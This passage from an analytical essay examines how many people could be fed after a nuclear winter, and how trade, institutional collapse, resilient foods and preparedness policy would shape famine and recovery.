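| Grain fed to livestock | Half goes to people instead | People's needs come first |
| New foods | None | Grown or manufactured on a huge scale |
| Food needed per person per day | 1,911 kilocalories | 2,100 kilocalories |
| Riots, hoarding, economic collapse | Left out | Left out |

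The difference in food needs works against Rivers and colleagues, because a given amount of food supports about 9 per cent fewer people at their higher figure. When they made assumptions close to those of Xia's team, they found enough food for 15 per cent of the world's people, compared with 19 per cent in the earlier study. Most of the gap therefore comes from what people do after the war. Rivers and colleagues added the changes one after another, with and without trade:

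| Changes made so far | People fed without food trade | People fed with food trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste, and crops for feed and biofuel gradually go to people | 29% | 52% |
| Stored food rationed | 37% | – |
| People fed before animals and biofuel plants | 51% | 69% |
| New foods | 68% | 109% |

These percentages are the share of people who could get 2,100 kilocalories a day if everyone else got nothing. The new foods are crops that tolerate cold, greenhouse crops, seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. They feed another 17 per cent of the world's people without trade and another 40 per cent with it. The gain is larger with trade partly because countries with long coastlines would soon grow more seaweed than their own people could eat, and the surplus would help only if they could export it.

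Rivers and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes need stable currencies, working banks and governments able to support new industries. Even their 15 per cent case assumes that food moves freely within each country. They therefore treat their survival figures as upper limits, especially without trade. They work mainly at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which develops and promotes these foods, so they may overestimate how quickly farmers and factories could produce them. To supply nearly 10 per cent of people's calories from seaweed, for example, factories would have to make about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, compared with about 224 tonnes a day in 2016.

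García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2024), in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, cite estimates that 36 per cent of the calories in the world's crops go to animals and 9 per cent to biofuels and other uses. If people ate all the crops themselves, they would have about 70 per cent more calories. The world could then lose about 41 per cent of its crops (1 − 1/1.7) and still have as many calories for people as it has now.

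Xia's team found something similar for a war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot. The world could still feed everyone if people ate the grain now fed to livestock, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. If trade stopped and only half the feed went to people, 2.5 billion people would go without food. They would starve because nobody had arranged for food to reach them, much as in Wollo in 1973, but on a far larger scale.

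High grain prices would leave more grain for people by making it unprofitable to fatten cattle. But *Calculating equilibrium cereal prices during a multi-year productivity shock* (Hinge, Gajewski and colleagues, 2026) finds that cereal prices could still rise more than tenfold in a long crisis. A family that earns five dollars a day and spends one on grain would then need more than ten dollars for the same grain. In Sen's terms, the family would have lost its entitlement to food, even if the next town still had a full warehouse. Feeding the family would take a ration, a subsidy or a cash payment, all of which require a government that can find the family and deliver what it promises.

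### What breakdown would do to the supply

A hypothetical example shows how much institutional breakdown could worsen a food shortage. A country's farms supply 1,500 kilocalories per person per day, but each person needs 2,100, so the country can sustain 71 per cent of its people (1,500 / 2,100). If breakdown wastes 30 per cent of the food, the remaining 1,050 kilocalories can sustain only 50 per cent. Waste here means food that rots, burns or never gets moved, like the beans that spoiled in Haiti's ports in 2008. It excludes food that thieves eat, since that still feeds somebody.

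Breakdown also cuts the next harvest. Hungry families eat some of the seed, so a tenth of the land goes unsown. Shortages of fuel and fertiliser cut yields on the rest by 15 per cent, the low end of Moersdorf and colleagues' range for the first year without industry. With workers sick or absent, a tenth of the crop goes unharvested. The second harvest is therefore 69 per cent of the first (0.9 × 0.85 × 0.9).

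| Kilocalories a day per person in the original population | Institutions hold | Institutions break down |
|---|---|---|
| First harvest | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Food that reaches people | 1,500 | 1,050 |
| Share of people it can sustain | 71% | 50% |
| Second harvest | 1,500 | 1,033 |
| Food that reaches people | 1,500 | 723 |
| Share of people it can sustain | 71% | 34% |

In the country whose institutions hold, the second harvest is enough for everyone who survived the first year. In the other country, half the people are still alive but there is food for only 34 per cent of the original population, so almost a third of the survivors also face starvation. After that, the food supply levels off if the damage to farming gets no worse, but keeps falling if farms lose more seed, fuel and workers in each hungry year.

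All these figures are illustrative, and 71 per cent of people could stay healthy only if somebody chose who eats and made the rest accept it. If everyone received an equal 1,500 kilocalories, nobody would have enough, and many people would weaken and die over the following months. A government that could enforce such a choice would be very powerful, and perhaps not one that many people would want to live under. North Korea's government made such choices in the 1990s.

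### How far history carries over

Evidence from regional famines probably makes a global famine look easier to stop than it would be. Outside help reached Russia in 1921, Württemberg after Tambora and Sri Lanka in 2022, but after a worldwide crop failure very few countries would have food to send. García Martínez and colleagues report that Australia, New Zealand and Uruguay might feed themselves even with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere. Argentina could feed nearly four times its own population if it stopped using crops for meat and biofuel. That would save many lives, but it would feed only about 180 million people, roughly 2 per cent of the world.

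The shock would also last longer than most relief systems can handle. Ming relief on the lower Yangtze failed once drought went on for more than a year. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that the world's food stocks would last about six months, while Jehn and colleagues cite an estimate of just under a year. Either amount would run out years before the sky cleared. Food production would also depend on factories far more than it did in Ming China or in Russia in 1921, when most people lived on the land and could farm with animals and saved seed.

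Modern states also have advantages over earlier ones. In 1959, China's leaders set grain quotas from harvest figures that were at least two years old. Governments now share estimates of crops and stocks throughout the year and can move grain across a continent in days. Britain rationed food and controlled prices in the Second World War, and Rivers and colleagues cite evidence that its poorest people ate better than before the war. Farmers in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands also switched from livestock and cash crops to staples during the war. Imported meat may have helped British diets too, but no country could count on meat imports in a global catastrophe.

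*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) makes the most detailed case for what a capable state could do. It asks whether the United States could survive if every crop died at once and it could import nothing. Food stocks are lowest in September, just before the maize and soya harvests. Even then they would last 21 to 22 months if the government rationed everyone to an average of 2,100 kilocalories a day, people wasted much less and nobody fed edible crops to animals. Under the same conditions, December stocks would last almost 70 months.

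In that time, American companies would have to build factories that grow edible bacteria on natural gas, a method some firms already use to make animal feed. Feeding the whole country this way would take about 16 per cent of its gas production and 6 per cent of its electricity. The factories would cost about 530 billion dollars, or 1.9 per cent of a year's national income. Richards thinks the country could probably build them in time, but with little room for error. The bacteria lack some nutrients, so people would need other foods or supplements.

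This result depends heavily on the kind of catastrophe. Richards chose the United States because it is probably among the best-placed countries, and deliberately assumes that the disaster harms only agriculture. That assumption might be close to the truth after an eruption, but in a full-scale nuclear war the United States would be one of the main targets and could be among the worst-hit countries. For poorer countries, the problem is that factories of this kind cost a lot to build. Rivers and colleagues find that even the cheaper new foods would come too late for many people in Nigeria, which has small stocks and a late growing season.

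State capacity can also make famine worse, as it did in the Soviet Union and China. A modern government could use the same grain inspectors, border guards and ration records to share food or to starve a minority it disliked. Better state capacity therefore makes mass survival possible, but not likely unless the people at risk have some power over the government.

### Would governments cooperate?

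The hopeful view is that governments would recognize that everyone does better with trade and would keep enough of it going. Rivers and colleagues give several reasons to think some trade would survive. Countries such as Australia would still have a surplus to sell. Governments might send food early in exchange for supplies later. New foods would also make exports easier to defend at home, since a country that can feed its own people has less reason to restrict them. The milder export restrictions of 2022 also suggest that governments can learn.

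The pessimistic position has more evidence behind it on cooperation between countries. Governments have repeatedly banned exports in response to shocks far smaller than a nuclear winter. Rivers and colleagues themselves expect most food trade to stop unless governments have agreed beforehand to keep it open. *The Global Food Trade Network as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a review of research on the trade network, treats trade policy as the main influence on the size of the 2008 and Covid-19 food shocks.

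Other researchers think domestic institutions could also fail. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, published in October 2026, Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security at the University of York, argues that even a limited nuclear war could set off failures in food, water, power and finance that would overwhelm governments just when people needed them most. Thomson and Ingram, writing for the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, note that at least 70 per cent of world trade is in or with the global North and that about 60 per cent of the world's servers are in the United States. If a war destroyed much of this trade and computing capacity, they suggest, societies in the southern hemisphere might collapse too.

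Losing foreign supplies could plausibly cause institutions to fail, since a port in Brazil, for example, may depend on foreign banks, fuel and spare parts. But a country's dependence on foreign suppliers in normal times is a poor measure of how badly it would cope without them. Sri Lanka's civil service kept working in 2022 when dollars and fuel ran short, while Somalia's state fell apart in a civil war that had little to do with foreign finance. Losing foreign supplies would do great damage, but whether a government then collapsed would depend partly on what it was like before.

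The Second World War suggests that the most likely outcome lies between general cooperation and general collapse. The British war cabinet fed people in Britain fairly well but would not divert ships to Bengal. Many governments would probably keep order and ration food at home, especially where the shock was moderate, while refusing to export food to people who had no political or military power over them. Countries that depend on food imports would then face the worst famines and the greatest risk of breakdown.

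At 47 million tonnes of soot, closed borders would leave billions without food, although equal sharing could feed everybody. At 150 million tonnes, even perfect cooperation could feed everybody only if the new foods worked. If they failed, the best scenario with trade would still leave 31 per cent of people unfed, and governments would have to decide who got food.

### How long recovery might take

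Most estimates of recovery time concern something much worse than the collapse of many states. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimated that humanity might take about 5,000 years to go from hunting and gathering back to industry, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. This is the sum of roughly 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial society and 500 to industrialise.

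The figure for the move to farming draws partly on radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites, which serve as a rough record of population. In that record, recovery from most prehistoric population declines took 100 to 500 years, and the longest recovery took 2,000. Societies that had experienced more frequent declines recovered faster. Jehn worries that modern civilisation could recover more slowly because it has little experience of such declines.

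These durations are a weak guide to rebuilding after a nuclear winter. They include the time people spent inventing things the first time, whereas survivors would still have books, seeds, tools and refined metal, but less coal near the surface. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 per cent to 25 per cent in some 50 years, but it could learn from and trade with countries that already had industry. Survivors might have no such countries to learn from. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial conditions is fairly likely and a return to industry is quite uncertain.

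For a catastrophe in which many states survived, recent cases are probably a better guide, though they lasted anywhere from about a year in Sri Lanka to most of two decades in Somalia. Both countries could trade with an undamaged world. The cold might last 10 to 15 years, so the more urgent question is whether a government could keep paying officials, repairing power lines and distributing seed for that long.

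### Preparations that would protect institutions as well as food

Governments have done very little to prepare. In *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history* (2026), Jehn asks them to include nuclear war, huge volcanic eruptions and continent-wide blackouts in their national risk assessments, agree on emergency trade rules in advance, and pay for pilot projects to produce food with little sunlight or without fertiliser.

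The pilots would cost little compared with what they might save. Rivers and colleagues put the cost of the research and demonstration plants at 30 to 300 million dollars, and the higher figure is less than a thousandth of Richards's estimate for the American factories. Richards also recommends drawing up the engineering plans beforehand, because stocks would run out so soon after the disaster began. A government would also find it easier to persuade people to accept rationing if it could show them a working plant and a date for the next one, though nobody has tested this.

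Trade rules are harder to get right, because an exporter gains by breaking a promise to keep selling. An agreement would probably hold better if it tied food to things the exporter needs, such as fuel, fertiliser or spare parts, so that a government that stopped exporting food would hurt its own farmers the next season. This idea follows the logic of the exchanges over time that Rivers and colleagues describe. No such agreement exists for a catastrophe of this size, and a nuclear war might destroy the means of enforcing one.

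Laws on livestock feed look like the best value. Rivers and colleagues warn that farmers and biofuel producers might have no financial reason to stop using edible grain in the first 6 to 12 months, when stocks would be largest. Without trade, feeding people before livestock and biofuel plants raises the share of the world's people who could eat from 37 to 51 per cent, and it needs no new technology. A law passed in a normal year could set out who must stop, when, and how much the state would pay them. If ministers improvised such a law in the first month of a crisis, they would be taking farmers' property without agreed terms, and Russia's experience from 1916 to 1921 suggests that many farmers would hide their grain.

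Accurate forecasts of the shock's severity would also help, and Hinge and colleagues found them critical to limiting the harm to people on low incomes. A government with six months of stored food will manage it very differently if it expects one cold summer than if it expects five. If it wrongly expects one, the stocks will be gone when the coldest years arrive. A wrong forecast could also destroy people's trust in the government just as it starts asking them to eat less.

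A loss of electricity requires different preparations, because most of the new foods need industry. Moersdorf and colleagues note that large power transformers are often made to order and take 12 to 24 months to build, so keeping spare transformers would protect water pumps, fertiliser plants and banks as well as farms. Where the power stays off, farmers would need seed, hand tools, draught animals and the knowledge to farm without machinery, all of which take time to produce.

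Larger food reserves help in every scenario, provided the government can guard and distribute them. Governments also need to plan carefully who gets rations first. A government might reasonably decide beforehand to prioritize the engineers who keep the power on and the drivers who move the grain, since many other people would starve without them. North Korea's rulers gave priority to workers in critical industries, but also to party officials. If parliaments and courts settle the order of priority in public before a crisis, a government will find it harder to add its allies to the list later.
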